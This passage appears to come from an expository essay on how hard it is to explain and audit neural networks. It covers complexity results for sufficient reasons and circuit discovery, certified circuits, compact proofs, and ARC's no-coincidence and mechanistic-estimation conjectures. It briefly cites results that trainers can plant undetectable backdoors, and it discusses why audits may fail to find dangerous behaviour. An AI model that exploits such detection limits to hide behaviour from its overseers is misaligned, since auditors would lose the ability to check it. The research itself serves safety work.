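Checking every case is a practical way to answer these questions for three inputs but not for 300. With that many inputs, the difficulty depends on the type of model. Barceló and colleagues compared three types. A *decision diagram* is a flowchart that tests one input at each step. Unlike in a decision tree, branches can rejoin, and in this study no path tests the same input twice. A *perceptron* multiplies each input by a weight and outputs yes if the total reaches a threshold, so the majority vote is a perceptron with weights of 1 and a threshold of 2. A *multilayer perceptron* is an ordinary ReLU network.

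| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | P | P | NP-complete |
| Checking a sufficient reason | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | Complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy |
| Counting completions | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Multilayer networks are the hardest to explain, or tie for hardest, on every question. The order of the two simpler models, decision trees and perceptrons, is less predictable. Finding the smallest sufficient reason, meaning the smallest set of input values that guarantees the decision, is NP-complete for decision trees. Many people consider trees the most readable models because anyone can trace a decision along a single path, but that path may test many inputs that made no difference. The same problem is easy for a perceptron, because the weights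 show how strongly each input supports the decision, and an algorithm can fix the inputs with the strongest support first.

Counting reverses the order of difficulty. It is as hard for a perceptron as for a deep network, because it amounts to counting the selections of weights whose sum stays within a limit. The difficulty comes from weights with many digits; if the weights are small whole numbers, an algorithm can count quickly by tallying how many combinations reach each possible total. Even with long weights, a fast algorithm can approximate the count for a perceptron. Barceló and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can do so for multilayer networks.

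The questions are already hard for networks with a few layers, so the table does not distinguish shallow networks from deep ones. On a finer scale of difficulty, they prove that finding the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, if the weights have few digits and a conjecture about that scale holds.

### Explaining one decision or all of them

An auditor may want a reason that covers every decision a model makes. A *global* sufficient reason is a set of inputs whose values always determine the answer, whatever the other inputs are. For the majority vote, this set contains all three inputs, because each decides the result when the other two disagree.

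Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, prove that a model has only one minimal set of this kind, unless its answer never changes. If two sets are both globally sufficient, any input outside their overlap is outside at least one of them, so changing that input never affects the answer. The overlap is therefore sufficient too. An algorithm can thus test the inputs one at a time and discard those that never matter, without searching through combinations.

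This makes the smallest global reason easier to find than the smallest reason for one decision. The problem drops from NP-complete to polynomial time for decision diagrams, and from the second level of the polynomial hierarchy to coNP-complete for multilayer networks. For a network with 300 inputs, an auditor needs about 300 verifier runs to find the smallest global reason.

For perceptrons, by contrast, reasons for single decisions are easy to find but global reasons are hard to find. Suppose all the weights are whole numbers and one input has weight 1. That input affects some decision only if some of the other weights add up to exactly one less than the threshold. Deciding whether such weights exist is the *subset-sum problem*, which is NP-complete, so finding a perceptron's global reason is coNP-complete.

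Global reasons often include nearly every input and so explain little. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) studies a more flexible definition that covers both single decisions and global behaviour. It scores each set of inputs by the probability that the decision stays the same when those inputs are fixed and the others vary at random. An explanation is a small set whose score reaches a chosen level, such as 95%.

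For a single decision, the score can fall when the set grows. In the majority vote at (1, 1, 0), fixing the first input gives a score of 75%. Fixing the third input as well lowers it to 50%, because the output then depends only on the second. An algorithm that starts with all the inputs and removes them one at a time can therefore stop too early, at a set that contains a smaller explanation.

The average score over all decisions never falls as the set of fixed inputs grows, so removing inputs one at a time always ends at an explanation that contains no smaller one. For the majority vote, the average is 50% with no inputs fixed, 62.5% with one, 75% with two and 100% with all three. If the average is over a fixed dataset, removing inputs this way takes polynomial time for any model that runs quickly, including a neural network. For a single decision, the same task is NP-hard for neural networks.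 Unless P equals NP, no fast algorithm can even guarantee a set within a bounded factor of the smallest size.

The global method is fast because its results cover only the recorded data. An auditor who needs a claim about unrecorded inputs still faces the ordinary verification problem.

### Structure that makes explanations easier

*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) shows that ensembles, which combine the votes of several models, can be hard to explain even when every member is tiny. For most of the questions in the paper, two perceptrons are enough to create this difficulty. One can vote yes when a weighted sum is at least 100, and the other when it is at most 100, so both vote yes only when the sum is exactly 100. Explaining their joint decisions therefore requires solving the subset-sum problem.

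A few decision trees are much easier to explain. A tree with 100 leaves sorts inputs into 100 groups, so three such trees produce at most a million combinations, which a computer can check one by one. A hundred trees with three leaves each have the same total number of leaves but can produce 3^100 combinations, or about 5 × 10^47. If an ensemble needs to be explained, a few deep trees are therefore better than many shallow ones. However, finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard even for one tree.

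An additive model applies a separate function to each input and adds up the results, as in a credit score that awards separate points for age and income. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) find in *Additive Models Explained* that the difficulty of explaining such a model depends on which values its inputs can take. If each input has a short list of possible values, an algorithm can try every value to find that input's highest and lowest contribution, then rank the inputs much as it would for a perceptron.

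With continuous inputs, this still works if the functions are splines (curves pieced together from simple polynomials), because their highest and lowest points can be found algebraically. It fails if the functions are neural networks, because a deep network with only one input can have exponentially many linear pieces. Even finding its highest value is then hard, and checking a sufficient reason is again coNP-complete. A designer can avoid this by rounding each input to one of a few values. If the model's coefficients are also stored with few digits, counting completions becomes feasible too.

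### Searching for circuits

The explanations so far are about a network's inputs. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* look inside the network for the part, called a *circuit*, that carries out a particular behaviour. They search by removing neurons or by *patching* them, which means replacing their outputs with values recorded on a different input. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, worked out how hard these searches are in multilayer ReLU networks. Transformers contain such networks, so the results also matter for neuron-level searches in language models.

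| Question | For given inputs | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Can at most k neurons reproduce the output on their own? | NP-complete | Complete for the second level of the hierarchy |
| Can removing at most k neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Can patching at most k neurons produce a chosen output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Do some k neurons overlap every circuit that reproduces the output? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
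| Does the output survive the removal of any k neurons from a given set? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Which circuit reproduces the output and has at least one neuron known to be essential? | P | Open |
| Which neurons respond to one list of inputs but not to another? | P | Open |

Anyone can check a proposed circuit on a given input by running it. Checking that it matches the network on all inputs is a verification problem, so the first question moves up a level in the last column. Adolfi and colleagues think this gap partly explains "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit matches the network on test data but not on other inputs.

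A hard problem can become manageable if some quantity in it is small. Suppose a search for k neurons among n took about 2^k · n steps. Finding 10 neurons among a million would then take about a billion steps, whereas trying every group of ten would take about 3 × 10^53. Adolfi and colleagues prove that, under a standard conjecture, no algorithm for finding a circuit that reproduces the output limits the exponential growth to k in this way, even if the network is shallow, has few inputs and outputs, and uses small weights. No fast algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, so accepting a slightly larger circuit does not help. Allowing a small chance of error does not help either.

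A fast algorithm can find a *quasi-minimal* circuit, which reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron known to be essential. An auditor lists the neurons in some order and removes them from the end of the list. The whole network reproduces the output and an empty one does not, so at some point removing a single neuron changes the output. The auditor can find such a point by repeatedly halving the search range, which takes about 20 runs for a network with a million neurons. The resulting circuit may still contain many unnecessary neurons.

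A computer can also test whether the output stays the same no matter which neurons are removed from a small set. A set of 20 neurons has about a million subsets, and the computer can try them all.

### Circuits with provable guarantees

Most methods test a circuit on sample inputs, so it may stop matching the network when an input changes slightly. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the verifier α,β-CROWN to rule this out within a region around chosen images. They connect the circuit and the full network to the same input, and the verifier must prove that the two outputs stay within a set tolerance of each other everywhere in that region. To find the circuit, they start with the whole network and remove one component at a time, keeping each removal only if the verifier can prove that the smaller circuit still matches.

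The tests used small image classifiers and TaxiNet, a benchmark from aircraft taxiing. The components were neurons in the MNIST network and filters in the others. A filter detects a pattern anywhere in an image. The table compares the proved circuits with circuits found by the same search with sample inputs instead of proofs. Sizes and times are averages per circuit.

| Network | Size, sampled | Sampled circuits that match throughout the region | Size, proved | Time, sampled | Time, proved |
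|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 0.23 s | 50 min |
| MNIST (digits) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 0.31 s | 10 min |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 0.11 s | 17 min |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 0.01 s | 3 min |

The proved circuits all match throughout the region and are only slightly larger, but finding them takes thousands of times as long.

To isolate a circuit, researchers replace the outputs of the removed components, usually with zero or an average. This is called patching, and the choice of replacement can affect whether the circuit appears to work. Hadad and colleagues can also prove that a circuit works for every combination of outputs that the removed components produce on a region of inputs. Proving this took about 90 minutes per circuit for CIFAR-10.

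Removing one component at a time can miss a smaller circuit. Suppose one component computes x₂, two others each compute x₁, and the network outputs 1 when an odd number of the three are 1. The two copies of x₁ cancel out, so the output is x₂. Removing any single component changes the output, but removing both copies of x₁ does not. Hadad and colleagues prove that their search avoids this problem if it requires both guarantees and the regions meet certain conditions. They also calculate a lower limit on the size of any circuit with these guarantees. In some runs the search found a circuit of that size, which proves that no smaller circuit has these guarantees.

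The guarantees cover small regions around particular images, and verifiers must improve before they can handle larger networks. An auditor who receives a certified circuit of 19 filters still has to work out what those filters compute.

### Shorter proofs from better understanding

Understanding what the parts of a network compute can let us prove something about the whole network without running it on every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on 151 small transformers, trained from different random starting points to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Their average accuracy was 99.92%. There are only about 16.8 million possible inputs, so the researchers could measure the true accuracy and compare their proofs with it.

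Each transformer has a single attention layer and no ReLU layers. The attention weight on a number is multiplied by about 3.4 for each increase of 1 in its value. The layer copies numbers to the output in proportion to these weights, so the model nearly always outputs the largest one.

Each proof combines a general argument with a calculation. The argument shows that the calculation, when run on the weights of any such transformer, never overestimates its accuracy. Running it on a particular transformer therefore gives a guaranteed minimum for that transformer's accuracy. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. These three proofs show the range of the 102 versions that Gross and colleagues devised.

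| Method | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2^47, about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2^25, about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Group similar inputs and assume the worst of each group | 2^21, about 2 million | 70.2% |

The 95.3% proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. For the input 50, 12, 7, 30, there are simpler inputs that keep 50 as the largest number and 30 as the last, and fill the other places with copies of one number from the original, such as 50, 12, 12, 30 and 50, 7, 7, 30. If the transformer answers 50 on all of these simpler inputs, it must also answer 50 on the original input, so there is no need to check inputs with four different numbers.

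The 70.2% proof also uses the finding that attention depends on the size of a number and hardly at all on the last number in the input. The proof can therefore treat all sufficiently small numbers alike. Grouping inputs this way makes the proof shorter, but an input counts as correct only if the worst case in its group is correct, so the proven accuracy is lower than the true accuracy.

A better explanation can recover part of that loss. Some components of the transformer hardly vary with one of the numbers they depend on. Gross and colleagues separated the average of such a component from the small variation around it, which raised the guarantee of the shortest proof from 35% to 70% with about the same number of operations. Guarantees also tended to be tighter for transformers that fitted the explanation more closely. The length of a proof and the tightness of its guarantee can therefore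 measure how good an explanation is. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) discusses this use of compact proofs, along with later work by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025).

The main obstacle was noise, meaning the small errors left by simplifying the network's matrices. A product of four matrices determines most of the attention pattern, and one simple component of this product is about 620 times as large as the next, so replacing the product with that component causes little error. Simplifying each of the four matrices separately would take less computation, and the errors are again small, but the proof then has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way, which made the resulting guarantee worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that networks often have no short explanation of why such errors don't build up, in which case a network could work well and still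 have no short proof that it does. They suggest settling for claims about typical rather than worst-case errors, as mechanistic estimates do.

### Do worst cases matter for trained networks?

Like the hardness results for verification, these theorems describe only the worst networks in a class. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this and call for research into what makes a model hard to explain in practice. Trained networks may be much easier to explain. Nobody designed the mechanism in the 151 transformers, yet they all behaved similarly. The certified circuit searches also regularly solved instances of NP-complete problems.

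Adolfi and colleagues reply that researchers know too little about trained networks to assume these networks have a convenient structure, and that worst-case analysis shows what is possible without that assumption. They also think the evidence so far counts against the hope that training makes circuits easy to find. Existing methods often return circuits that don't match the network on new inputs, contain unnecessary parts, or change with the settings of the analysis. One well-known method removes components one at a time and runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in general. Adolfi and colleagues suggest it gets interesting results because it is good at finding quasi-minimal circuits.

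These failures are consistent with the theorems but are weak evidence that the theorems explain them. A search can fail because the method is poor, or because the behaviour is spread across the whole network and no small circuit exists. Neither kind of failure would show that a better method must take exponential time. In the compact proofs, the guarantees became loose because errors accumulated, and the researchers had already found the mechanism through ordinary experiments.

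If a fast method finds no small circuit for some dangerous behaviour, one may still exist, because the theorems show that, unless P equals NP, no fast method can find a small circuit in every network that has one. An auditor would need evidence that the method works on similar networks before treating the failure as reassuring, for instance from tests on such networks with deliberately planted circuits.

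## What can the internals reveal when no proof is available?

An auditor who has neither a proof nor an explanation of a system can still run it and observe its behaviour. With unlimited time, the code or weights may add nothing to what the auditor learns this way, as the Rice–Shapiro theorem implies for semi-decidable properties. But the code can help a great deal when time is limited.

### What code adds to running a program

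In 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that for some functions, the text of every program that computes the function reveals something that nobody could feasibly learn by running it. They were studying obfuscation, which aims to rewrite a program so that it behaves as before but its text reveals no more than running it would.

The proof uses two programs that share two secret numbers, a and b, each 300 bits long:

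- LOCK returns b if its input is a, and 0 for any other input.
- TEST takes the text of a program, runs that program on a for a limited time, and returns 1 if the result is b and 0 otherwise.

Anyone who has LOCK's text can give it to TEST, which returns 1. If a dummy that always returns 0 replaced LOCK, TEST would return 0. Scrambling LOCK's text makes no difference, because TEST runs the program instead of analysing its text. But a person who can only send queries to the two programs cannot tell LOCK from the dummy. LOCK returns 0 unless the query is a, and a guess has a 1 in 2^300 chance of being a. TEST returns 0 unless the query is a program that turns a into b, and such a program is just as hard to guess.

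One program can do the jobs of both LOCK and TEST if an extra input bit selects between them, and anyone who has the program's text can run it with that text as input. A circuit takes inputs of a fixed size, too small to hold a description of the circuit, so Barak and colleagues used encryption to extend the result to circuits.

These functions are as contrived as CONTRARY, the program that defeats halting checkers. The theorem rules out a method that perfectly obfuscates every program, but it does not show that anyone can learn anything useful from the weights of an ordinary trained network. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* proves that, for some families of networks, a trainer can tamper with a model in a way nobody can detect, even from the complete weights.

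### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

Between these extremes, nobody knows how much the internals of a typical system reveal about its behaviour. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that does theoretical research on AI safety, has turned one version of this question into a precise conjecture. The conjecture starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. For example, nobody has proved that the digit 3 makes up a tenth of the decimal digits of π, but if it made up 11% of them, mathematicians would expect to find a reason.

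The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* applies this idea to reversible circuits. These consist of logic gates that never turn two different inputs into the same output, so the whole circuit never does either. Let C be a reversible circuit that takes 3n bits and returns 3n bits. It has property P if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that ends in n zeros. The conjecture states that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, which takes a circuit C and a string π, such that:

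- for every C with property P, there is a π of length polynomial in the size of C for which V accepts C and π;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits C, no such π exists.

The string π serves as an explanation. A random circuit here has n² layers of n gates. Each gate acts on three randomly chosen bits and is equally likely to be any of the 40,320 reversible operations on them.

Property P would be an outrageous coincidence in a circuit that behaved like a random permutation, meaning a random reordering of all the possible strings of 3n bits. Take n = 10. Of the 30-bit inputs, 2^20 or 1,048,576 end in ten zeros, and each has a chance of about 1 in 1,024 of producing an output that ends in ten zeros. About 1,024 of them should do so. The chance that none does is about

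(1 − 1/1,024)^1,048,576 ≈ e^−1024

which is less than 1 in 10^444. For general n it is about e^(−2ⁿ).

But some circuits obviously have P. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns any input ending in zeros into an output ending in ones, and π can describe this. For large n, a circuit with P is far more likely to have it because of such structure than by chance. When n is 20, a random circuit has 8,000 gates, and the probability that they all match those of a simple bit-flipping circuit is about 10^−37,000. The probability that a random permutation has P is only about 10^−455,000. The conjecture is the stronger claim that for every circuit with P, some short string π makes V accept.

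V cannot succeed just by running the circuit. A typical circuit violates P on about one in 2ⁿ of the inputs that end in n zeros, so when n is 100, a tester would need about 10^30 runs to find a violation. The center's first attempt at the conjecture used the property "always outputs 1", and it failed partly because V could have run the circuit on a few random inputs and accepted if they all gave 1, without using any explanation.

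### Why the conjecture says 99%

The second condition lets V accept some circuits that lack the property, so π can be evidence that falls short of proof. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no discernible pattern. For n = 10, there are only 1,024 relevant settings of the scrambled bits, each with a chance of about 1 in 1,024 of giving an output that ends in zeros. The circuit therefore has P with a probability of about 1/e, or 37%. V has to accept such a circuit whenever it has P, and the only structure π can describe is the unchanged first n bits, so V will presumably also accept similar circuits that lack P.

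If V never made this kind of mistake, NP would equal coNP. This is what the center means by replacing 99% with 100%, although read literally that change would also forbid V to accept the circuits that have P. The argument converts a question about an ordinary circuit into one about P. Let D be any circuit with n input bits and one output bit, and build a reversible circuit that takes three blocks of n bits, x, y and z:

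1. It leaves x and y unchanged.
2. If D(x) = 1, it leaves z unchanged.
3. If D(x) = 0, it flips every bit of z.

When z is all zeros, the output ends in n zeros exactly when D(x) = 1. The new circuit therefore has property P exactly when D never outputs 1, that is, when D is unsatisfiable. (The post's footnote mistakenly says "satisfiable" here.) An infallible V would give every unsatisfiable circuit a short certificate. Recognising such circuits is coNP-complete, so NP would then equal coNP. Conversely, deciding P is in coNP because a single offending input refutes it, so if NP equals coNP, an infallible V exists.

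The 99% requirement allows V to be wrong about circuits built from logic puzzles in this way, provided that all its mistakes together make up no more than 1% of random circuits. This makes the conjecture much weaker than NP = coNP and easier to believe. The conjecture may also be impossible to prove. The Alignment Research Center thinks that if it is true, it is probably independent of ZFC, because no proof could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance.

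### Restating the conjecture for neural networks

Dunbar and Aaronson's *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (October 2025) proposes a version of the conjecture for random neural networks. The rare property in this version is that no input in a given set makes all the network's outputs negative. If each output is independently as likely to be positive as negative, the chance that an input makes ten outputs all negative is 1 in 1,024, the same as for the ten zeros.

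The comparison works only if the network's outputs on different inputs are nearly independent. Dunbar and Aaronson show that in wide, deep random networks with suitably scaled weights, this depends on the activation function, which each unit applies to its total. The function must be nonlinear, and it must average zero when the total follows a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). Tanh qualifies because its positive and negative values cancel. ReLU averages about 0.399, so it qualifies only if every unit subtracts that average from its output.

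A positive average adds a shared component to the signals from any two inputs at every layer, and the effect accumulates. If two inputs to a very wide network produce totals with a correlation of 0.5, the correlation two layers later is about 0.68 with ordinary ReLU and 0.36 with the shifted version. With more layers, it approaches 1 with ordinary ReLU and 0 with the shifted version. A deep random ReLU network therefore treats nearly all inputs alike, so if one input avoids an all-negative output, it is unsurprising that the others do too.

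For most activation functions, the width must grow exponentially with the depth to give near-independence. The derivation ignores some small effects of finite width and concerns untrained networks. Dunbar and Aaronson are agnostic about whether the restated conjecture is true. If the original conjecture is true, they see that as evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure in a system. If it is false, inscrutable circuits may be common, and AI models may contain them.

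### Competing with random sampling

Property P concerns an event that never happens, but an auditor may need to know how often an event happens. The usual method is to run the system on random inputs and measure the fraction of runs in which it happens. This works badly for rare events, since an event with a probability of one in a billion will probably not appear in a million runs.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* illustrates how knowledge of the internals could help. Suppose a detector reports a catastrophe only when three conditions all hold, and each holds on one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, all three hold with probability 10^−18, so seeing this happen once would take about 10^18 random samples. Estimating each condition's probability separately and multiplying the results takes about 3 million samples.

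The saving in samples depends on the three conditions being independent. If one input in a billion triggered all three, the true probability would be about 10^−9, a billion times the estimate, and the 3 million samples would have only a 0.3% chance of including such an input. The auditor therefore has to establish from the network's structure that the conditions have no common cause, because the samples will not show it.

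The center's *matching sampling principle* is a conjecture that knowledge of this kind is always available in some form. Take a network with weights θ whose input has two parts, a context c and a remainder x. For a given c, the task is to estimate the network's average output over random x. The principle states that every architecture has an estimator, and every θ has an explanation π at most a constant multiple as long as θ, such that for every tolerance ε:

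1. The estimator, given θ, π, c and ε, takes at most a constant multiple of the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times.
2. Its squared error, averaged over random contexts, is at most ε² times the average variance of the output.
3. The estimator is *mechanistic*.

The second condition requires the estimator to match the expected error of 1/ε² random samples, so with ε = 0.01 it must do as well as 10,000 runs.

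The estimator is given a context because, if it had to answer only one question about each network, π could just be the answer. With a context of 100 bits there are about 10^30 questions, far too many for π to list the answers, so π has to contain something that helps with most of them. The principle does not require an accurate answer for every context, since a context could encode an arbitrary program that π has no information about.

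"Mechanistic" has no formal definition, but Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, gives the working rule that an estimator must never rely on the assumption that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose a network takes 100-bit inputs, a rough analysis of its structure suggests an average output of 0, and it outputs 1 on each of 100 tested inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator would count those 100 outputs and keep 0 for the rest, which gives 100/2^100. A mechanistic estimate of 1 would require an explanation of why the network always outputs 1.

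Small circuits show what such an explanation might contain. Take "(x₁ and x₂) and (x₂ and x₃)", where each variable is 1 with probability 1/2. Each bracket is true with probability 1/4, so treating them as independent gives 1/16. The right answer is 1/8 because the brackets share x₂, and π can include this fact. If a circuit with 100 input bits depends on only ten of them, there may be nothing more to explain than which ten. π can list them, and the estimator can then check all 1,024 cases. If it has time for only 512, its error will be a little smaller than that of 512 random samples, which is why the principle is only that the estimator can match sampling.

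Matching sampling is a weak guarantee for rare events. Suppose a catastrophe has a probability of 10^−18 and ε is 0.01. The permitted error is 0.01 × √(10^−18) = 10^−11, ten million times the probability itself, so an estimator that answered 0 would pass. The center is counting on an estimator that matches sampling on every network to do far better on highly structured networks, such as trained ones.

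### Explanations that exist and explanations that someone can find

The principle, like the no-coincidence conjecture, is only a claim that a suitable π exists. Finding π for a finished network could be infeasible, just as searching for a small circuit is NP-hard. The Alignment Research Center therefore also proposes a version in which a second algorithm builds the explanation while the network is training. This algorithm is given the same random choices as the training algorithm and can run for at most a constant multiple of the training time. The estimator then has to be as accurate as sampling, on average over training runs.

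This requires more than full inspection as auditors usually understand it, because someone has to follow the training, and an auditor who receives only the final weights has missed it. The estimator does not have to check the explanation, so the explanation is not a certificate. Suppose a trainer tried millions of random networks and kept the one with the most unusual average output. An algorithm that tracked the search could record this, but there may be no short way to show it from the weights. The center accepts unverifiable explanations because the guarantee covers the whole procedure, including the algorithm that produces them. An outside auditor would have to trust whoever ran that algorithm.

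### Estimates for wide random networks

The clearest success so far came in May 2026 and concerns untrained networks, for which no explanation is needed. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies ordinary layered networks with n units in each layer and random weights. Given the weights of a particular network, the task is to estimate each output's average over inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution.

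The method carries a description of the whole distribution of values through the network, one layer at a time. For example, if a ReLU unit has weights 2 and −3, bias 1, and two independent standard normal inputs, the weighted sum plus bias is normal with mean 1 and variance 2² + 3² = 13. A standard formula then gives the unit's average output, about 1.99, without running the unit on any input.

In later layers the distributions are no longer exactly normal, because ReLU sets negative values to zero. Wu and colleagues describe them with *cumulants*. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and those of third and higher order measure how far the distribution departs from normal. The algorithm calculates each layer's cumulants from the previous layer's cumulants and the weights, ignoring most cumulants above a chosen order K. A higher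 K gives a more accurate result but takes longer.

For a network of width n and fixed depth, random sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a squared error of about ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², which is faster by a factor of n, ignoring constants. Their proof assumes that the activation functions are polynomials and that the target squared error shrinks at least as fast as 1/n² as n grows. They believe the proof extends to other activation functions, and their experiments use ReLU.

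In networks with 4 hidden layers of width 256, the best versions beat sampling across computing budgets that varied by a factor of about ten million. In some cases they matched its accuracy with less than a hundredth of the computation. Wu and colleagues averaged the results over five random networks and used about 17 billion samples to find the true values.

They also tested rare events by making the final units output 1 if their total exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output is a probability. The algorithm used about as much computation as 5,695 samples. With that many samples, an estimate of any probability below about 1 in 5,700 is worse than guessing zero. For probabilities of about 1 in 570,000, the algorithm's typical error was under 30%. It was more accurate than every other method tested until the probabilities were nearly as low as 1 in 57 million.

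The method has been less successful outside this setting. In a trained network, a few high-order dependencies between units may matter a great deal, and the algorithm would leave them out. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* suggests that an explanation, updated at every step of training, could identify which ones to track. It also reports that the algorithms often run more slowly than sampling, even when they do fewer arithmetic operations, because nobody has optimised the code. The method also requires inputs that follow a distribution with a known formula, and there is no such formula for the messages people send to a chatbot.

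Wu and colleagues used the estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, adjusting its weights to reduce the estimated difference between the two. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training on samples.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes estimators that roughly match or beat sampling on random problems other than random networks, such as counting the assignments that satisfy a random 3-SAT formula. Its method for the permanent, a quantity computed from a table of numbers, still does worse than sampling.

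### The problem of depth and the estimation contest

Depth is the main obstacle within random networks. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most a constant times (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers, n is the width, and the constant depends on K. This bound depends on depth and width only through their ratio.

On May 28, 2026, the Alignment Research Center opened the warm-up round of a contest to improve on its algorithms. Entrants receive the weights of random ReLU networks and must estimate the networks' average outputs within a fixed number of arithmetic operations. They may use any method, including sampling, but the center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* predicts that the best possible algorithms will avoid sampling entirely. In Phase 1, the first main round, however, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according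 to *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, a post from AIcrowd, the company that runs the contest. The organisers made the networks wider and shallower for Phase 2 so that methods based on cumulants could compete.

The table sets the contest beside the experiments of Wu and colleagues.

| Networks | Width | Layers | Depth ÷ width | Cumulants compared with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
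| May 2026 experiments | 256 | 2 | 1/128 | About 1,000 times more efficient |
| May 2026 experiments | 256 | 4 | 1/64 | About 10 to 100 times more efficient |
| May 2026 experiments | 256 | 8 | 1/32 | Less efficient once K reaches 4 |
| Contest, Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 | Best entries mostly variations of sampling |
| Contest, Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | A cumulant method reached about tenth place while the round was open |

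The cumulant method in the last row comes from 504aldo, a one-person team. 504aldo published it in *Everything we tried* before the round closed, along with 25 ideas that had not worked, and did not expect to catch the leaders. The team's placing is provisional because AIcrowd bases the final ranking on a private re-run with new networks. Submissions closed on October 17, and a contestant's post gives November 15 as the date for announcing the winners.

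In Phase 1, sampling did better than the present algorithms on deep networks, even though the contest's organisers hoped for the opposite. This is evidence against those algorithms, but weaker evidence against the matching sampling principle, which predicts that a good mechanistic method exists, not that anyone will find it within a few months.

### Objections to heuristic arguments

All these estimates, like the case for thinking that Antihydra never halts, are *heuristic arguments*, which treat quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection. Some critics have doubted that there can be a general theory of such arguments. Logic establishes what follows from given premises, while statistics starts from assumptions about how data arise, and mathematicians can use both without a single system underlying them.

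The no-coincidence conjecture partly answers this question. In the circuit that leaves its first n bits alone, logic is enough to show that those bits never change, while the 37% chance that the circuit has property P comes from treating the rest of it as random. Neither part of this explanation is much use without the other, so a verifier for such circuits would need a language that can express both. Nobody knows whether one language could cover every circuit with the property, which is the subject of the conjecture.

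Another objection is that "mechanistic" is too vague to test. Winer concedes that there is no clear definition, but notes that earlier public accounts of the research, including one about its obstacles, leave out much of what is now central to it. The center also tried to replace the word with a formal criterion. The squared error of random sampling after t runs is proportional to 1/t, so the errors add up like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. The researchers conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always does slightly better, so that its errors have a finite total. If so, they could have searched for estimators with a finite total, a goal precise enough for AI systems to work on, and hoped that these would be mechanistic.

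On December 4, 2026, the center announced a counterexample found by an internal OpenAI model, in a note by Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*. The counterexample, which they checked in Lean, disproves a closely related conjecture, and they conclude that the main one is very likely false. The formal test had another weakness, because some refined kinds of sampling pass it without being mechanistic. Hilton and colleagues regard the result as only a small setback for the matching sampling principle, which requires an estimator to match sampling but not to beat it. But the principle still depends on a word that nobody has defined, so for now nobody can prove or refute it as a whole.

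The most serious objection for an auditor is that the reason for a system's behaviour may be impossible to find. The behaviour might depend on the factors of a 1,000-digit number, when only the system's builder knows those factors and nobody else can work them out. This does not refute the no-coincidence conjecture, because the factors are short enough to include in the explanation π. It also does not refute the version of the matching sampling principle that builds explanations during training, because an algorithm can record the factors when the builder chooses them. But neither reply helps an auditor who has only the finished system.

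## What can designers and auditors do within these limits?

No general method can check every system both correctly and quickly, so people who need an answer have to accept a slower, narrower or less certain one, or build a system that is easier to check. Designers can do either, but auditors usually receive a finished system, and what they can learn about it depends on the access that the law or a contract gives them.

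### Choosing what to give up

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) organises these choices around the soundness, completeness and tractability of a verification procedure. A complete procedure, in Agarwal's sense, certifies every aligned system for all possible inputs, and a tractable one runs in polynomial time. Agarwal argues that a procedure can have any two of these properties but not all three. "Aligned" here means scoring high enough on a mathematically defined objective, so the argument takes the specification as given.

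The argument has two theorems. One is that a sound and complete procedure cannot be tractable, because checking ReLU networks is NP-hard and Rice's theorem covers Turing-complete systems. The other is that a sound and tractable procedure cannot be complete, because a verifier can query a system on only finitely many inputs in polynomial time, and another system may behave identically on all of them and differently elsewhere.

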